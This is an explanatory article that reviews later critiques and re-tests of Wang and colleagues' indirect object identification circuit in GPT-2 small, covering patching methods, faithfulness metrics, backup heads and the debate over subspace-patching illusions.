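# Critiques and re-examinations of Kevin Wang's indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

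## What did Wang and his co-authors claim, and how did they test it?

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is a group of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In 2022 Kevin Wang and four colleagues proposed it to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Their paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's computation as steps a person can follow. The paper covered a whole task, from input to output, in a model trained on ordinary text. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders called the circuit the most studied in any language model in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

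Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Steinhardt was also at UC Berkeley. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) lists Wang as a Harvard freshman.

### The task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call the repeated name the subject (S) and the other name the indirect object (IO). S1 and S2 are the subject's first and second occurrences, and END is the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers built the test sentences from 15 templates, filled at random from lists of 100 first names and 20 common places and objects, with the two names in either order.

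They score the model by its logit difference, which is the IO name's logit minus the S name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. A difference of *d* makes the IO name *e*^*d* times as probable as the S name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranked IO above S in 99.3% of them. That percentage compares only the two names. The model gave the IO name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as its test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

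The score uses only two names because subtraction cancels anything that raises both equally, such as whatever leads the model to predict a name at all, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. So the circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not how it comes to predict a name.

### The proposed circuit

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Every word position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that heads and MLPs read from and add their results to. MLPs work within a single position, while attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from the receiving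 position with a "key" from each position up to that point. The closer the match, the more of that position's "value" the head brings over.

In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads provide the same signal by a longer route. Previous token heads copy "John" onto the word after it, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, but here the circuit uses them to point to the earlier "John". At END, the word "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and write it into the queries of the name mover heads. This makes the name movers attend less to both Johns, so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

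| Class | Heads | Active at | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy S onto the next word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Detect the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Detect the repetition via S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turn name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the IO name to the output |
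| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over if the name movers fail |

The negative name movers push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The circuit counts each head only at its own position, so it makes up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. The reported number of heads has varied, and the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that published it in 2023, gives 28.

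### Patching and ablation

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output, mostly with variants of activation patching, which means running a model on one prompt with a chosen activation copied in from its run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs: a clean prompt, to store the activations; a corrupted prompt; and the corrupted prompt again with a single stored activation put back. If the right answer returns, that activation matters. One can also copy from corrupted to clean, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress is a different experiment. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Corrupting heads one at a time will miss a pair of heads if either can do the job alone.

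Ordinary patching disturbs everything downstream of the patched head, so it cannot separate a head that writes straight to the output from one that works through another head. Path patching can. Wang and colleagues introduced it, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later generalised it to any set of paths through a network. The original version goes as follows:

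1. Choose a sending head and a receiver, for example the queries of the name movers.
2. Run the IOI sentence with the sender's output taken from a different prompt. Hold every other head at its original output and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only that input, and measure the drop in logit difference.

The "different prompt" is what the paper calls an ABC prompt. It uses the same template with three different names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, no single name is the right answer.

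Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is arbitrary because later layers may rely on a head's usual average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt. To test their circuit, they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over ABC prompts built on the same template. This removes what varies between those prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what they share.

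Averaging over the wrong prompts can ruin the experiment. The team's companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, describes an early version that averaged over the IOI sentences themselves. Because all of those sentences contain a repeated name, the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect.

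### Evidence for the roles

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Corrupting the direct path from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the output caused a large drop in logit difference, and the more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly their output favoured it (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position and passed it through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that position. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

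What the S-inhibition heads transmit took more untangling. The researchers replaced the output of all four with output from altered sentences, which misreported either where the repeated name first stood or which name it was. The normal logit difference in this experiment was 3.55. Reversing the position information alone took it to −0.99, so that the model now preferred the wrong name. Reversing the identity alone left it at 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits the results fairly well:

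logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

The position and identity variables are each 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and identity is 0 when the name is random. The mean error is 7% of the normal score. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. The position signal also seems to carry relative position, since substituting output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance from S1 to S2 changed nothing. How the model encodes the signal remained unknown, and later attempts to find it along a single direction in activation space led to a separate dispute.

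The evidence for the early heads is weaker. Altering the position information in the duplicate token and induction heads reproduced at least 88% of the drop seen with the S-inhibition heads, which makes them a plausible source of the signal. Most of them also showed the attention patterns their names imply on random sequences of tokens, though heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 did so weakly enough that the paper calls them "fuzzy". Wang and his co-authors say they ran out of time for further checks, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads copy positions.

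To check that they had found every name mover, the team ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because, to the team's surprise, backup heads had filled in. The team kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects that belonged to no other class. Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved like name movers, and one of the others mainly copied the wrong name. The authors guess that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, made the model robust to such losses.

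### Tests of the whole circuit

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the model, and *F*(*C*) the average when only the circuit's heads work normally and mean ablation has replaced the rest. (MLPs stay in place throughout.) As a percentage,

faithfulness = 100 × *F*(*C*) / *F*(*M*)

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" 12, a difference of 4, and the circuit alone gives them 14 and 11, a difference of 3. The circuit is then 75% faithful, since faithfulness here compares only the differences. On average, the full model's difference was 3.56 and the real circuit's was 0.46 lower, which makes the real circuit 87% faithful. Miller and colleagues later found that this figure depends heavily on the method of ablation.

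A high score here does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and his co-authors also tested a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. It scored within 0.1 of the full model, a closer match than their main circuit, which has twice as many heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a general problem that they call unsolved: a partial circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance if it leaves out the components that push against the right answer.

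Wang and colleagues added two criteria because faithfulness alone was not enough. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model when the same heads are removed from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the gap between *F*(*C* without *K*) and *F*(*M* without *K*) should be small. If the model had two interchangeable mechanisms and the circuit included only one, removing that one would stop the circuit from working but not the model. There are too many sets to test them all, so the team tried random sets and whole classes of heads. The gaps were small, and the full circuit clearly beat the naïve one on these tests. The team then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several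 classes, and the team could not say what the heads had in common. Under this search, the full circuit did about as badly as the naïve one.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing that head as well changes the score. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some passed narrowly. With the name movers and negative heads removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41. A change in either direction counted, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

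### The authors' own reservations

Wang and his co-authors used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the full model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This is decent evidence that detecting duplicates matters, though they grant that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. The circuit also does not fully explain the model's behaviour on these sentences, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which they had not analysed.

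MLPs are the largest gap in the account. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all those after the first took the logit difference to −1.1. The authors left the role of MLPs to future work, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They were also unsure how far the result would generalize to other models. A first look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behaviour. In his suggestions for further work, which Nanda lists in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Conmy mentions that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task by composing MLPs.

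The team is franker in the companion post, where they call the project "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a task they expected to be able to explain. They report that the standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40%, that they had no good hypothesis for the spread, and that the model probably uses subtly different circuits for different templates. In the comments, one author reports a stricter check with causal scrubbing, a method that resamples every activation a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. About 50% of the logit difference survived when the paper's heads and connections were kept intact and the MLPs were free to act, compared with 22% when only the direct connections between heads were kept. Both figures varied enormously from sentence to sentence. Another commenter quotes ICLR's programme chairs, who had wanted a "stronger and more critical limitation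 discussion" and fewer overstated claims.

The paper makes three claims that could each be wrong independently, and later researchers have tested all of them. The first is that these particular heads matter for the task. The second is that they play the roles in the table, with a signal about the repeated name passing from the early heads to the name movers. The third and boldest is that together they account for the behaviour, though the greedy search results had already cast some doubt on this in 2022.

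## How much do the results depend on the way they are measured?

Wang and his co-authors made many small decisions, such as which word to change in the corrupted prompt, what to replace a head's output with, and how to score the result. Most of these had reasonable alternatives. From 2023 on, other researchers made different choices and compared the results. Their searches repeatedly found heads from Wang's list, though never all of them at once. The 87% faithfulness score varied much more with the choice of method.

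### Finding the heads

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search in 2023 on 500 prompts. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one head's clean output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. Swapping names changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes a normal IOI sentence with the opposite answer. Gaussian noise keeps the word but adds large random numbers to its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. They also compared two scores, the logit difference and the probability of the IO name.

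| Words corrupted | Method | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Name swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 | Name swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| S2 | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | Random names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
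| S1 and IO | Random names | Probability | 9.9 | none |

Every head in the table belongs to Wang's circuit, which is good evidence that these heads matter. But no setting identifies even half of the circuit's 26 heads, and Zhang and Nanda conclude that Wang's team needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes that no single combination of corruption and score recovers the whole circuit.

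Noise also makes head 0.10, a duplicate token head that should help, appear to hurt when the effect is measured by probability. The head reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappears. Noise disrupts the name movers too. On clean prompts they give the IO name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a name swap they behave the same way with the names reversed, but under noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on the IO name and 0.21 on S1. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information.

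Head 11.10 lowers the score of the right answer, so restoring it should make the IO name less probable. After a name swap, this effect is not detected when it is measured by probability, because the IO name has an average probability of only 0.03 and no head can lower it by more than that. The average effect across heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a head had to reach −0.027 to count. Head 11.10 reached −0.022. With noise instead of a name swap, the IO name starts at 0.13, which leaves more room to fall, and both negative heads are detected. The logit difference does not have this problem because logits have no lower bound.

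The choice of which word to corrupt matters most for detecting the name movers. Corrupting S2 finds 9.9 at best and always misses 9.6 and 10.0. Replacing S1 and IO with random names while leaving S2 unchanged finds all three, but none of the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda argue that the results differ because changing S2 changes which name is the answer, while changing S1 and IO changes the names that the name movers copy. A head's absence from one experiment's results is therefore weak evidence that the head is not part of the circuit.

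Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names, trying the swap on more than one word, and scoring with the logit difference. Wang's team had already used real names and the logit difference, so the study mostly supports Wang's method. The methods differ in that Wang's ABC prompts have no right answer, whereas Zhang and Nanda prefer corrupted prompts that are valid examples of the task.

### Scoring the whole circuit

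In 2024, Miller and colleagues examined the 87% figure. They identify six choices that go into designing this kind of test, and found that no two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same six choices.

| Choice | Some options | Wang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes |
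| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, another prompt's value | Mean |
| Word positions | All, or only those outside the circuit | Only those outside |
| Direction | Remove the clean signal, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Target | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang's team described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so connections between the circuit's heads that are not part of the circuit could still affect the output.

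When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. The score was also consistently lower when the test ignored word positions, leaving the circuit's own components intact at every position and ablating everything else at every position. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, later put figures on the choice of replacement value. The same 26 heads scored 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with resampling and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. (Their scale subtracts the score of an empty circuit, so the 0.956 is not directly comparable with 87%.)

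Smaller details also affected the circuit's score, which was higher on sentences that name the subject first and rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. Wang's team had used about seven per template. The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang's method averages each pair and then divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher percentages on the real data.

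The second calculation is fragile because it can produce an enormous percentage for a sentence on which the full model barely prefers either name. This probably explains the outliers in the tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues report, but not the spread among ordinary sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the average looked good even though the circuit did much better or worse than the model on many sentences.

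Miller and colleagues argue that some of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to the attention head in the second layer, carries only the position of each character. Resampling from another string leaves the positions unchanged, so a circuit without this connection still works perfectly. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must include the connection. Both circuits are correct, and which one a researcher should find depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

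The IOI equivalent is the mechanism that leads GPT-2 small to predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include it and mean ablation for those who take it as given. But this explains only part of the variation they found. Averaging and resampling over ABC prompts both preserve whatever those prompts share, so the gap between 0.956 and 0.644 cannot come from a different definition of the task. It more likely arises because resampled heads pass on specific wrong names, while averaged heads don't favor any one name.

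They think two of the choices do have a right answer. A circuit specified by edges should be tested by its edges, and one specified by word positions should be given a test that distinguishes between positions. Wang's circuit specifies both, and its median score on a test that does both was well over 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that node tests can make a circuit look better than it is, because they let its heads use connections that nobody identified. Here those connections seem to have lowered the score, which brought it closer to 100%.

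### Errors and thresholds

GPT-2 small nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so a circuit can match it closely on average without reproducing any of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately for sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. With mean ablation, Wang's circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the former but only 15.2% of the latter. With resampling, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%.

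When the model makes an error, its scores for the two names tend to be close, so its answer is easy to reverse by accident. But the circuit still agreed with the model less often on errors than on correct answers when the researchers compared cases that were equally close. They then searched all 144 heads, at the word positions where the circuit leaves them out, for outputs that would make the circuit reproduce the errors. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised the agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Restoring comparable random combinations worked less well, as did shifting the output towards the subject's name. In some sentences the restored outputs changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, so the missing parts act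 partly through the mechanism Wang's team described. These results are strong evidence against the claim that the 26 heads account for the behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they matter.

Researchers also choose how high a score a circuit must reach. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) ranked all 32,491 connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, then kept more and more of them until the circuit reached a given target score. The model had first been given ordinary training on a further billion tokens.

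Elimadi needed 512 connections to recover at least 70% of the effect of swapping the names, 1,000 to recover 85%, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 connections raised the share recovered only from 87% to 91%. The tested sizes roughly double at each step, so the number needed for 95% lies between 8,000 and 16,000, and a better ranking of the connections might find smaller circuits. Even so, a circuit that recovers just under 90% of the effect can look compact because it leaves out many small contributions.

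The length of that tail depends on training. Elimadi also trained a copy of the model on the same text adversarially, perturbing the input embeddings in whatever direction most increased the model's error. This copy needed 1,000 connections for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, although it did the task almost equally well.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The ablation can even supply part of the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences in which both names appear twice, such as ones that mention that Mary was happy before John hands over the drink. Wang's team had tried such sentences on the full model but not on the circuit. Nainani and colleagues also tested a longer version in which "Mary" appears three times, and used 200 prompts of each kind.

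| Sentences | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after adding edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| IO name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| IO name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The full model found these sentences harder, as one would expect, while the circuit remained nearly perfect. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and named the effect "S2 hacking". It works as follows:

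1. In Wang's circuit the duplicate token and induction heads work only at S2, the second "John". Mean ablation replaces their output everywhere else, including at the second "Mary".
2. The circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is a repeat and no such signal about "Mary".
3. The S-inhibition heads pick up the only signal there is and turn the name movers away from "John".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary", which is always the right answer.

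The attention patterns fit this account. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6 attend about equally to the two repeated names. In the ablated circuit, all four attend more to "John", and 8.6 gives S2 more than twice the attention it gives the second "Mary". S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend more to S2 even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time when both names appear twice.

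The researchers then used Wang's path patching method to search for the circuit that the model uses on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, and no others with a large enough effect to add. The original circuit lacked edges carrying input from the second "Mary" to the previous token and duplicate token heads. Adding 10 such edges to the original 110 lowered the circuit's score to 0.765 of the model's. The longer sentences needed another 10 edges for the third "Mary".

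Nainani and colleagues present this as evidence that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, which seem to keep their roles. But the simple procedure of discarding every repeated name does not generalize, because the full model detects that both names are repeated and must still select one. How it does so is only partly clear. The model does better when the IO name comes first, and previous token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name came first, so the selection may begin there.

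### The size of the intervention

Patching from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean can give different results, even on the same two prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to interactions between the patched head and the rest of the model. For example, a model might score 4 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Restoring one head in the corrupted run raises the score to 3, but corrupting that head in the clean run lowers it only to 3, because a backup compensates. The head's measured effect is 3 points in the first test and 1 in the second, and the interaction is the second minus the first, or −2.

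In GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved a head's activation from its clean value towards its corrupted one, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters. The correlation between the head rankings from the two directions was 0.919 with swapped names, but 0.509 with the ABC prompts that Wang's team used for path patching. This further supports Zhang and Nanda's preference for swapped names.

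Because heads interact, adding up their individual effects is also unreliable. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with values from ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads evidently push towards the wrong name when the circuit's heads are replaced.

Backup heads are the hardest to find by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well a ranking separates the backup heads from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages. Ranking them by how much more they matter once the main heads have been ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whatever the replacement value.

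Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether these heads are backups at all. They treat an ablation as a dose on a scale set by a pair of prompts with the names exchanged. Let *m* be the midpoint of an activation's values on the two prompts and Δ the value on the second prompt minus the value on the first. Replacing the activation with a value *v* gives the dose

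λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with its value from the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the other. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which overshoots the other prompt's value, while replacing it with an average of 3.2 gives a nearly neutral dose of 0.1. If the two values are 3.1 and 2.9, the same average gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. In the IOI circuit, mean ablation of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 is neutral for the typical pair of prompts, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs with 9.6 and 8% with 9.9.

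Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose to heads 9.6 and 9.9 together over 300 pairs, and measured how much each of ten heads in layers 10 and 11 contributed to the right answer. In seven of them, the contribution rose roughly linearly as the name movers' signal weakened. On this account, the heads always counteract the name movers' signal, rather than switching on when the name movers fail, and ablating the name movers reduces this counteraction. The seven include four of Wang's eight backup heads, but the effect is strongest in negative name mover 10.7, whose slope is seven times the next largest. The contribution of the other negative head, 11.10, followed a curve until the researchers controlled 10.7 as well.

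The straight line is a good approximation rather than an established law, because the extra doses the researchers used to check it lay between the doses they had fitted. The result also depends on the unablated runs, and without them two of the seven heads no longer pass the test. If the result holds up, "take over if the name movers fail" is the wrong description of at least some of the backup heads, though they would still belong in the circuit.

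## Can patching a single direction give a false account of the circuit?

Wang's team found that the S-inhibition heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared, but did not find how the heads encode that position. To find the encoding, a researcher has to patch something smaller than a head. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can mislead. They found a direction that appears to carry the position signal in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. The developers of the search method they used disagreed with them about what this result meant.

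### Patching along a direction

An activation in GPT-2 small's residual stream is a list of 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Much evidence suggests that language models represent features as directions in such spaces, and that these directions don't have to line up with individual neurons. "Which name came first" is a good candidate for a single direction because it has only two values.

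To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, one runs the model on prompts A and B and measures how far each activation lies along *v*. If these distances are *p*_A and *p*_B, patching from A into B gives

new activation = old activation + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

The patch leaves everything orthogonal to *v* as it was on prompt B. In the IOI experiments, A might begin "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and B "Then, John and Mary went to the store", with both continuing "John gave a book to". The right answer to both is "Mary". But if *v* encodes the order of the names, the patch should make the name movers avoid the wrong position, and the model should answer "John".

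Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns *v* by gradient descent. DAS patches along a trial direction, checks whether the output changed as intended, and adjusts the direction without changing the model's weights. The training objective depends only on the output, so any direction that produces the intended change scores well, regardless of the mechanism.

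### How the illusion arises

A patch along *v* can succeed only if the two prompts differ along *v* and moving along *v* can change the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that the sum of two unrelated directions can have both properties, even if each direction has only one. One direction is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but nothing later in the model responds to it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but normally does not vary.

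Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input *x* produces the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns *x*. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the network is running on *x* = 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and we patch in from *x*′ = 5, where the state is (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch instead along an equal mix of the first two units, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

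1. The two states lie 5/√2 and 1/√2 along *v*, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by *v* gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives a hidden state of (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch produced the right output without changing the unit that carries the input. It used the variation in the first unit to push the second unit to a value it never normally takes.

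Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in almost any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer compresses 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. The hidden activations will reflect the signal passing between the two components because the layer takes the residual stream as its input. Some combination of these activations will also write the same signal back, because the layer's output weights can produce any direction in the residual stream.

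### The experiment at layer 8

The MLP in layer 8 is a natural place to look because it sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang's team found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in its hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last word of the prompt. They tested the directions on prompts with names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not used in training. Their score is the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

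They then split each learned direction into a part that affects the output of later weights (connected) and a part that does not (disconnected), and patched each part alone.

| Location | Part patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | Connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | Disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| | Whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
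| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | Connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | Disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| | Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, even though that part has no effect on its own. The three-unit network shows the same pattern. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that gives the strongest illusion in theory. Using 100 directions instead of one did not help. The preference then fell by 62%, but it fell by 17% when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts of those directions separately.

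The residual stream direction passes the same checks, though the check for connection is looser here because every part of the residual stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted as connected only the 192 dimensions that affect the queries of the three name movers. They also calculated which direction would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 is identical and two random directions would score about 0.03. Finally, they measured what each head and MLP writes along the learned direction, and only the S-inhibition heads' output depended on which name came first. DAS had no information about heads, so this is good independent support for that part of Wang's account.

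In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues generated an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its output was about as large as the real layer's. They learned a direction in this layer's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in output to the real layer's output. This changed the logit difference even more than patching with the real weights did. So the effect depends on where the layer sits in the model, and the direction in layer 8 is not evidence of anything the layer learned.

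### The reply from the developers of DAS

Geiger and several other developers of DAS answered in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They begin with the three-unit network and apply the check to its third unit, the direction everyone considers acceptable. Since the output is twice the second unit plus the third, a change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) counts as disconnected. The connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check the acceptable direction is an illusion.

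The figure of 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, in a patching formula that assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse, but here it removes the discrepancy.) The check still fails, though, because the illusory direction now passes as well. The network has only one output, so the connected parts of both directions are the same once they have the same length. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the acceptable one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The case against layer 8 is less affected by this problem, because the experiment there did rescale the parts, the layer has 768 outputs,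 and the control with random weights does not use the check.

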